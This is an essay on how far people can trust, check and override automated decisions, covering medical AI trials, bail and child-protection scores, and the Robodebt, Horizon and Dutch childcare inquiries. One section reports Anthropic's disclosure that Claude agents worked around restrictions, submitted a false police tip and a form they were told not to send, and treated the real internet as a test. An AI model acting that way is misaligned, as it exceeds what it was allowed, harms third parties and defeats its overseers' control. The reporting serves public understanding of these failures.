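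How often the software is wrong probably explains much of the difference between these radiologists, whom AI helped, and the mammography experiment, where wrong suggestions had such a large effect. Suppose a reader is right about 80% of mammograms when the software is right and 20% when it is wrong, which is close to the figures for inexperienced readers. If the software is wrong about 30% of mammograms, the reader is right about 62% overall (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%). If the software is wrong about only 2%, the reader is right about 79% overall, despite being just as easy to mislead.

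MASAI therefore shows that the software and radiologists together worked for the women who attend screening in Sweden, at the actual rate of cancer there and with radiologists whose decisions had consequences. It does not show that radiologists can catch the software's mistakes. If a clinic bought a new scanner whose images the software could not read reliably, errors could become much more common, and a good result from the old scanner would give little warning of the harm.

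The trial also tested only one AI system in one national programme. It did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused trouble) or deaths from breast cancer. This also matters for the values condition, because women want screening to help them live longer or better, and a higher detection rate is a proxy for that.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when people can easily check its advice. In a trial of 685 people having colonoscopies, software that marked possible growths raised the proportion of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Doctors can check a mark by looking at that spot, whereas checking a language model's diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one's own. This difference would explain why AI helped in the colonoscopy trial but not in the GPT-4 trial, though Sánchez presents it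 as a hypothesis that nobody has directly tested.

Microsoft's study in *Science* in October 2026 compared doctors with an AI system that worked alone. The system, MAI-DxO, started with the patient's first complaint and chose which questions to ask and which tests to order, whereas earlier tests had mostly given AI a complete summary of the patient. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83.2% of the time, and general doctors with reference materials were right 36.1% of the time. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The system's tests would have cost roughly a third to a half as much as the doctors'.

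This large advantage makes the case against ignoring such a system much stronger. If the emergency result held on real wards, doctors working alone would, on balance, get about one in three diagnoses wrong that the system could have got right. The harder cases somewhat overstate the system's advantage, since they would normally go to specialists, and Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* notes that no specialists took part. It also reports that GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, solved 78.9% of those cases, so most of the advantage came from the underlying model rather than Microsoft's way of organising it.

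Unlike simpler benchmarks, the study tested the assumption that somebody has already picked the relevant facts from everything a patient might say. But a second AI system, called the gatekeeper, answered MAI-DxO's questions from records that clinicians had already compiled. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and leave out what embarrasses them. If the nurse had not written down that the 71-year-old man's skin was clammy, the gatekeeper would have had no record of it.

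Because the doctors and the AI worked separately, the study also doesn't show whether doctors would use MAI-DxO well. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that its researchers plan to test it with a Boston hospital on triage in emergency waiting rooms. That should show more about how it performs with patients, but whether it helps staff will depend on who has the final say and what staff do when they disagree with it.

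### Whether people can tell competence from shared values

People who are good at spotting wrong outputs might still not notice that a system serves someone else, because an accurate output can look the same whoever benefits from it. They may therefore rely on a general impression of the system. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett examined one such impression in nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants.

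In one study, participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, whose intelligence experts had rated as extremely high or very low. The description did not mention morality, but participants expected both Tom and OmegaAI to be more moral when their intelligence was rated extremely high. In another study, participants were told partway through that a scientific breakthrough had made Tom or OmegaAI far more intelligent. This raised expectations of OmegaAI's morality more than of Tom's, and it increased trust in OmegaAI but not in Tom.

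Part of this inference is reasonable, because a more intelligent system may well know more about moral rules and be better at predicting who will get hurt. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral competence, which covers that kind of knowledge, and moral motivation, such as wanting to avoid harm or treat people fairly. They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those were.

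Participants still expected greater intelligence to improve motives, though they expected it to improve competence more. In a study of 362 people, making the AI more intelligent raised its expected moral motivation by 1.07 standard deviations, while the same change raised Tom's by 0.56, even though participants had learned nothing about either one's goals. When Myers and Everett asked people directly how greater intelligence would change an agent, moral motivation also predicted trust better than moral competence did.

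Making a system like YouTube's recommender more intelligent might only make it better at keeping people watching, yet viewers could take its improved suggestions as a sign that it cared about their interests. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable AI models currently tend to agree more with human moral judgements, but they attribute this mainly to safety training by developers. People who infer good values from intelligence may therefore often be right, but they may be wrong about a capable system whose developers skipped that training or gave it a different aim.

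The studies are limited because OmegaAI was imaginary and the participants, British people recruited online, knew almost nothing about it except its intelligence. Someone who had used an AI product for a year might judge its values from how it had behaved. Participants were also not simply naive about intelligent machines, since greater intelligence did not make the AI seem less dangerous to them. In one pilot study, people who read optimistic predictions about AI's intelligence expected it to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

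These findings are another reason not to treat public surveys of trust in AI as evidence about trustworthiness. Trust in OmegaAI rose after participants read a short passage about its intelligence, although the passage gave no evidence about its goals. A country's average trust rating could similarly rise after a month of impressive AI news, even if the software used in its hospitals had not improved.

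Such surveys are still useful for predicting whether people will accept AI or avoid it. A low rating might show that people have noticed a real problem, but someone would have to examine the systems to find out.

### Remedies for over-reliance

After the mammography experiment, the radiologist Thomas Dratsch suggested showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons, and making sure that they feel accountable for their own decisions, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Researchers have since tested several ideas of this sort. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts to improve how people rely on AI succeeded in seven, made reliance worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

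Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding explanations to AI advice made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed these experiments and found that explanations were associated with gains in experiments where participants learned whether their answers were right, and with losses in experiments where they didn't. A possible reason is that people need this feedback to learn which explanations accompany good advice. However, the comparison is between different experiments, so other differences between them could be responsible. If feedback does matter, explanations might do little for a nurse whose shift ends before she finds out what happened to her patients.

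Showing the system's confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis either. A more elaborate version did better in a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of them. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three different language models. This second group's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the first group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

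This result is encouraging, but the gain might be quite small in practice. Qazi and colleagues inserted the errors themselves, so the three models that rated the recommendations were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. Models trained on similar material may share some of their natural errors, in which case the light could be green when the doctor most needs a warning. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it's unclear which of them helped. Neither would show whether a recommendation put the hospital's interests ahead of the patient's.

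Making people decide before they see the output is another common suggestion. Sánchez describes good practice as doctors forming their own ideas first and then treating the output as one more piece of evidence, but offers this as a framework, not a tested remedy. Most of the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed used several steps, in which people typically gave an answer, saw the advice and could then change their answer. Since the results were so mixed, deciding first evidently doesn't make people good at telling right advice from wrong. It may still help, but finding out would require a comparison with people who see the advice straight away.

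Deciding first is useful even if it changes nobody's mind. If the nurse recorded her own view of each patient before seeing the score, the hospital could count how often the score changed her view and check whether the changes were for the better. This would give some evidence of whether she was using the score as advice or following it out of habit.

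## Studies of systems in use

Researchers can deliberately put errors into AI advice about fictitious patients, but it would be unethical to do this in a child-protection hotline or a criminal court. To learn how people there handle wrong outputs, researchers have to study accidental AI errors in real cases decided by trained staff. Such studies avoid two weaknesses of the experiments, which often used novices and rarely had much at stake.

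The main weakness of these studies is that researchers can often see outcomes only for the option somebody chose. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants before trial, and 12 of them miss a court date or are arrested again. An algorithm would also have released 80, including ten whom the judge kept in jail. Eight of those 12 are among the 70 defendants whom both would release. Nobody knows what the other ten would have done, so the algorithm's total could be anywhere from 8 to 18, and researchers can't tell from the records whether it would have been lower than the judge's 12.

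This uncertainty can be very large in practice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large American city. They calculated that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the researchers assumed the best or the worst about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

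### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

The problem is less serious when the records cover everyone, whatever the system recommended. This is roughly true of the best-known audit of a health-care algorithm, because hospitals record patients' illnesses whether or not the patients get extra help.

American health systems run programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had its inputs, its predictions and data on the patients' later health, which outside researchers rarely get. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients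 for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient typically had to be sicker to qualify for extra help. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients getting that help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

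The software predicted the cost of care about equally well for Black and white patients. The mistake was to use cost as a proxy for need. Black patients in the sample cost more on average than white patients, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540, but they also had more active chronic illnesses, at 1.90 compared with 1.20. Dividing cost by illnesses gives about $4,400 per illness for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients. This comparison is crude, since people also need care for other things, but it shows how a model can predict spending correctly and still underestimate how ill somebody is. Checking the predictions against costs would not have revealed this problem of construct validity.

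The stated aim was to find people with complex health needs, but the assumption that cost reflects need was false. A hospital that only wanted to find its most expensive patients could have relied on the score. The programme would still have been open to objection under the values condition, because it would have favoured people who already had better access to care.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering nearly 3.7 million patients, and again found that Black patients had more chronic conditions, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Other researchers have since used the case to develop ways of finding such errors earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method for comparing possible targets, here total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. The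 method identified the least biased target using data on only 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available. A hospital could therefore run such a check fairly cheaply before buying software.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returns to the same case to study which facts about patients the software should use. More information can do harm when the software is predicting the wrong thing. For example, including how far patients live from a clinic might improve predictions of cost, because those who live far away go less often, but it would also lower their scores even when they are just as ill as people who live nearby.

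Counting illnesses instead of cost doesn't fully solve the problem, because doctors can count only the illnesses they have diagnosed. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025) warns that if doctors underdiagnose minority patients, measures based on diagnoses will underestimate the disparities. The true gap between patients with equal scores may therefore have been larger than 4.8 to 3.8. The programme also relied on the assumption that the sickest patients would benefit most, but some of them may have been too ill for extra appointments to help much.

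*AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) recommends a "proxy audit" before a health system starts using such software, to establish what the target measures and for whom. It also recommends continued checks on who enrols. Even if a score ranks everyone's needs correctly, the programme could remain as unequal as before, because people who qualify may not take up a place if they distrust the hospital or don't speak the language its staff use.

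### A sepsis score in other hospitals

Even a score with a sensible target can do worse in a new hospital than its developer expects. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model in 2018 that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually judge such models by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who will develop sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who won't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled later studies by outside researchers, covering 922,754 cases, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Individual results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level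 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), so the model did as well as Epic had reported in some places and no better than chance in others.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest several reasons in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. One is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, and so learns little from a score that rises afterwards.

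Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The second version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and it did better than the original at every site. The table shows the results when they set each site's threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

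| Health system | Threshold needed | AUROC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The most striking difference is in the threshold, which was 37 at Emory and 14 at a hospital in Michigan. If the Michigan hospital had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many patients whom its own would catch. A score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at Emory, even though both hospitals had bought the same product. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but more false alarms per true one than Oregon or Emory, partly because sepsis was rarer among its patients.

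The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour for anyone without a blood count, and excluded patients who already had sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases in Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there (0.6 × 0.7).

The model's measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers count patients or individual scores, and over what period. At Emory, a quarter of the patients it flagged developed sepsis at some point in their stay. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and only 4% of the scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours.

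Because the alerts were live during the study, they may have changed the outcomes that Wong and colleagues used to judge them. If an alert led a doctor to treat an infection before it damaged any organs, the patient never developed sepsis and the alert counted as false. An alert could also prompt the tests and antibiotics that form part of the study's definition of sepsis, which would make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that neither effect was very large, although the two could have cancelled each other out.

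By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic, but more than 100 health-care organisations still used the original. The better results in 2026 are no reason for those organisations to trust the older model.

### Judges who overrode a bail algorithm

Neither of these audits shows whether staff would have done better by ignoring the score. Angelova and colleagues examined this question for 62 bail judges, who handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm estimated this risk and recommended release or detention. The judges detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

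To estimate what jailed defendants would have done, Angelova and colleagues used the fact that defendants arrested at the same time and place get a judge more or less at random. Suppose one judge releases 80% of low-risk defendants, of whom 10% get into trouble, while a more lenient judge releases 90%, of whom 11% do. If the trend continues, a judge who released the whole low-risk group, including people whom most judges would jail, would see about 12% get into trouble. They made such estimates at many levels of risk and then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that no judge would come out worse merely for being lenient.

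About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Across all judges, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to override.

The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had similar years of experience but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses. After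 someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants who had no connection to that case.

Most of these judges had little chance to learn anything useful. They usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that included the algorithm's recommendation, and the hearing generally took less than five minutes. The results might have been better if the judges had questioned defendants before deciding. The city also could not reserve overrides for the best judges, because the estimates were too imprecise to identify them reliably.

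Following an algorithm more often doesn't necessarily improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail people, with little change in misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes how much a judge risks by making a decision, presumably because a judge who followed it is easier to defend if something goes wrong. A judge may therefore agree with the algorithm for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

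### Hotline staff who corrected faulty scores

Staff at a child-protection hotline did better when their software malfunctioned. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool that scored most calls about possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Staff used the score to help decide which families to investigate. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would end up in care, it labelled an investigation "mandatory", but staff could still decline to investigate if a supervisor agreed.

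The county later discovered that the tool had been reading some of its data as zeros, including families' past contact with child welfare. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and found that most of those staff had seen were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, but 57% of those that should not have had the label. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in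 that range. This outcome exists only for families whom staff investigated, so it can't show how many children they missed.

Staff evidently used the tool, although they could have produced much the same pattern by ignoring it. After the tool was introduced, they investigated more of the highest-risk cases and fewer of the low-risk ones, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the corrections mainly to the information available to staff. Staff had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still contained the history that the tool was reading as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and people hired later might never acquire that skill. The tool didn't explain its scores, and it isn't clear whether an explanation would have helped. Staff might have spotted the zeros, or they might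 have trusted the summary and stopped checking the records.

The hotline workers still investigated more than half of the families whom the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, and below the highest scores they showed little sign of noticing overestimates. Unlike the very experienced readers in the brain-scan experiment, they had no marked spot to inspect when the tool raised a false alarm. They might hear something alarming that the score didn't reflect, but a calm call couldn't prove that a child was safe.

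The bail and child-welfare results are compatible. The bail algorithm was working as its designers intended, so judges could improve on it only by knowing something it left out. The hotline staff needed only to know something that the child-welfare tool was meant to take into account but had got wrong. The studies also measured success differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly checked whether staff acted in line with the corrected score, which could itself have been wrong about a particular child.

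### Systems that act before anyone can object

A judge or hotline worker can override a score because it has no effect until someone acts on it, but an AI agent carries out tasks itself and may have acted before anyone checks.

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that, during tests and internal use, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the company called most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task as given. This is close to overriding instructions.

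Some of the cases look more like results of false assumptions. In July, a model that was making up and performing example tasks on random web pages sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It had instructions not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but they did not explicitly forbid submitting forms, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Whoever wrote the instructions apparently did not foresee that an ordinary form could do harm. In another case, described in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the same model had instructions to stop before the final submission but submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page.

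Anthropic identified two recurring problems after a separate set of more serious incidents, which it disclosed earlier in 2026. Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The first problem is a false assumption, and the second concerns the system's goals. Each makes the other worse, because a system has less reason to avoid harm if it wrongly treats its surroundings as a test, and less reason to check where it is if it gives little weight to harm.

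The October report doesn't show how often agents behave this way. It covers only cases that one company found in its own models, many of which began with unclear or impossible tasks. Anthropic also said the effects had been minimal. But people outside the company give agents unclear tasks too, and the report is fairly good evidence that systems don't always stop when told to.

It also shows that human oversight can come late. The model sent the false tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it ten weeks later, on 28 September. The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam in the police website's records, rather than because a person had overridden the model. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. In the company's tests, its new safeguards blocked every reported case, though it already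 knew about those cases. Limits that an agent cannot get around protect people better than a right to reverse its actions weeks later.

### When overriding improves outcomes

People improve on a system's output when they know something relevant that the system lacks or has wrong, and can tell it apart from things that only seem relevant. The hotline staff had the correct records, and the best judges paid attention to mental health and drug use. Most of the judges also had extra information, but using it made their decisions worse. The nurse's hospital could check whether patients with clammy skin get worse more often than expected from their scores. If they do, her observation is worth acting on.

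Overrides also help only in cases that somebody examines. In the health-cost programme, doctors could consider patients above the 55th percentile, but the software did not refer anyone below it, however ill they were, so giving doctors more discretion would not have helped a sick patient at the 50th percentile. When a system predicts the wrong thing for everyone, changing what it predicts is better than relying on staff to correct it for each patient.

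Whether an organisation should allow overrides in general depends partly on how often its system fails. Suppose that overrides cause two extra mistakes per 100 cases while the system is working, and prevent 20 per 100 while it is broken. Allowing them reduces total mistakes only if the system is broken more than about 9% of the time (one-eleventh). If it is broken less often, it would be better to restrict overrides while it works and allow them freely when there are signs of a fault. Somebody must then notice the fault, and the people best placed to do so may be the staff whose overrides the rule restricts.

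Organisations can find out which situation they are in by asking staff to record a reason for each override and following up the results. A hospital could also recheck a random sample of the patients whom neither the score nor the staff flagged. A court can't jail or release people at random to get better data, so it would have to compare judges, as Angelova and colleagues did.

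## Public inquiries and court rulings on automated decisions

Public inquiries can find out what managers knew about a score's faults. Researchers who study systems in use seldom can, though they can often see what staff did with the score. The Royal Commission into Robodebt, Australia's scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

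Robodebt applied a formula that officials had chosen, and Horizon, the accounting software behind Britain's Post Office scandal, kept branch accounts. Neither was AI in the sense of learning from data. Both are still relevant to whether people should trust AI outputs, because the harm came from how officials interpreted the systems' outputs and treated anyone who disputed them. Both problems could arise with a learned system, which would probably be harder to challenge. Robodebt ran for more than four years even though its false assumption can be stated in one sentence.

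### Income averaging in Australia

Australians on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. Robodebt took the tax office's figure for the whole year and spread it evenly over the fortnights, a method known as income averaging. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Peter Whiteford, a professor who wrote an expert report for the Commission, explains that the debts came from the difference between this average and what people had reported.

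Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and then loses the job. In the other 13 fortnights they earn nothing, draw benefits and correctly report that they have no income. They earned A$26,000 over the year, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar above A$150, the supposed overpayment in each fortnight on benefits is

0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$425

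Over 13 fortnights this comes to A$5,525, although the person owes nothing.

The tax office's total was right and the software divided it correctly, so a proof that the program met its specification would not have revealed the error. Smith made a similar argument about the Thule missile alarm. Someone who really earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while on benefits would have the same yearly total and the same calculated debt, and would owe it. A mismatch between the two records was therefore a reason to ask for payslips, but it did not show that anyone owed money.

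Averaging gives the right answer for some people. If someone on benefits all year earns A$200 and A$600 in alternate fortnights, their benefits should fall by A$25 and then A$225. Averaging reduces them by A$125 each fortnight, which gives the same total. Averaging goes wrong when people draw benefits for only part of the year, or earn less than A$150 in some fortnights. Whiteford points out in *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and particularly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. The assumption of stable earnings was therefore least reliable for many of the people the scheme was checking.

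The scheme also left recipients to disprove the debt, which is one of the changes to look for when an output replaces a person's judgement. It covered payments going back to 2010–11, so someone who got a letter in 2016 might have needed five-year-old payslips. If they could not find any, the average stood. The department already had their fortnightly reports, but gave more weight to an average that did not show what they had earned in any particular fortnight.

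The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that income averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called averaging "patently unreliable" without other evidence. She also found it remarkable how little interest officials had shown in whether the scheme was legal, how little they had considered its effects on recipients, and how far they would go to oblige ministers who wanted savings.

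Officials had warnings about the scheme. It was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department did not appeal to the next level, where a loss would have been public. As a result, the department kept using the formula for everyone except the people who had successfully challenged it.

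The scheme's aims seem to have kept the false assumption in place. Averaging errors like the one in the example produced extra debts, which counted as savings, so officials who wanted savings had little reason to look for the errors. A department that mainly wanted to pay people the right amount might have dropped the formula in 2016. But good intentions would not have made the formula more accurate, and recipients would have got false debts for as long as anyone used it.

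By November 2019 the government had raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Commission found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides. In 2020 the government settled a class action by agreeing to repay more than A$720 million, drop about A$400 million in demands and pay A$112 million in compensation, or roughly A$280 a person. The victims went back to court after the Commission uncovered new evidence, and on 4 September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* puts the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion.

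One of the Commission's 57 recommendations was to create a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. Such a body could at least have noticed that the tribunal kept rejecting the same calculation.

### Horizon and the presumption about computers

The Post Office introduced Horizon in 1999 to keep the accounts of its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran many of these branches. When a branch had less money than Horizon calculated it should have, the Post Office often treated the shortfall as evidence of theft or false accounting. It could bring prosecutions itself, and between 2000 and 2015 it secured the convictions of more than 700 subpostmasters, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*.

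A change in the law of England and Wales made these prosecutions easier. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on a computer record in court had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, a body that reviews the law. The Post Office had also argued for the repeal. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

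In theory, a subpostmaster could defeat the presumption by producing evidence of a fault. But Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?* explains that the effects of Horizon's bugs were not visible from a branch. The Post Office also did not disclose the faults it knew about, so defendants could say that the software must be wrong but couldn't show how. The prosecution still had to prove its case in general, but the burden on the most important issue, whether the software was reliable, had moved to the defendants, who had the least information about it.

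The barrister Paul Marshall argues that the presumption also rested on false assumptions, because the Law Commission wrongly believed that operators can usually see computer errors and that most errors come from what operators type in. If both were true, a subpostmaster who could not explain a shortfall would look suspicious.

In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 subpostmasters against the Post Office, the High Court found that errors in its Horizon accounting software could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. In 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining Horizon convictions. A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that some senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that its data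 were always accurate. The inquiry also heard evidence that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

The Post Office described Horizon as "robust", and for most branches on most days it may well have been. Even so, a shortfall in its records was weaker evidence of theft than that description suggests. In a hypothetical network of 10,000 branches, 20 might have a dishonest subpostmaster in a given year. Software that produced no false shortfall in 99.8% of branches would still produce false shortfalls in the other 0.2%, which is 20 branches. Half of the 40 shortfalls would then be false, assuming that the two groups don't overlap and every theft shows up as a shortfall. The same problem arose in the screening programme, where most positive results were wrong because few people had the disease. A court that presumed the computer was right would have no reason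 to ask how common real theft was.

The Ministry of Justice began to reconsider the presumption in January 2025. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports that the ministry asked whether prosecutors should have to prove that software was working before a court accepts its output. Solicitors Journal reported that the presumption was still in force that October, and no replacement appears to have followed by late 2026. Computer Weekly's *Change to rules on computer evidence will be an ‘outcome’* reports that John Bartlett, the Post Office's head of investigations, told the inquiry he expected a return to the older practice.

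Simply restoring section 69 might make prosecutors prove that a phone works before they can use a text message. The Ministry warned that a new rule could slow prosecutions and would not stop organisations from hiding evidence. A narrower rule could require the owner of a complex system to hand over its error records whenever somebody plausibly disputes an output. Those records would have been more useful to the subpostmasters than a general statement that Horizon was working.

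Disclosure of evidence is becoming more automated. In July 2026 the British government accepted proposals to let police use AI to review and summarise the material in a case, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. An average fraud case has more than four million documents, so some automation seems unavoidable. But if the software misses a report about a bug, the defence may never learn that it exists.

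### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority's benefits office used a model to score applications for childcare benefit, and staff checked those with the highest scores. The model had learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. Officials also used nationality to search for organised fraud. In 2018 they still held records of dual nationality for about 1.4 million people, although these should have played no part in decisions since 2014. The regulator ruled these practices unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. Low income also raised an applicant's risk score in the model.

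An incorrect application is a poor proxy for fraud. Parents may fill in a form wrongly because Dutch is not their first language, or because their working hours keep changing. A model could therefore predict mistakes fairly accurately and still direct suspicion at honest people. Using nationality would have been objectionable even if non-citizens did make more mistakes, because officials treated people as suspects for something other than their own conduct. On the rights reading, the values condition can fail here even if all the system's assumptions are true.

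Human review offered little protection. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff who checked high-scoring applications were not told why the model had selected those applications. A parent who failed to document part of their childcare costs could have to repay a whole year's benefit, which often came to tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the administrative courts, which had upheld the harsh repayment rule for years. The government resigned in January 2021.

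The model accounts for only part of the harm to tens of thousands of families. It helped determine which parents officials checked, but the repayment rule set how much they had to repay for a mistake. Selecting parents at random would have spread the harm more fairly, but the rule would still have ruined many of them.

### Why inquiries give no failure rate

Governments set up inquiries after something has gone badly wrong, so inquiries cannot show how often systems fail. If the three countries had 30 large automated systems of this kind, three disasters would mean that one in ten had failed. If they had 3,000, the rate would be one in a thousand, but the findings about Robodebt, Horizon and the Dutch model would be the same.

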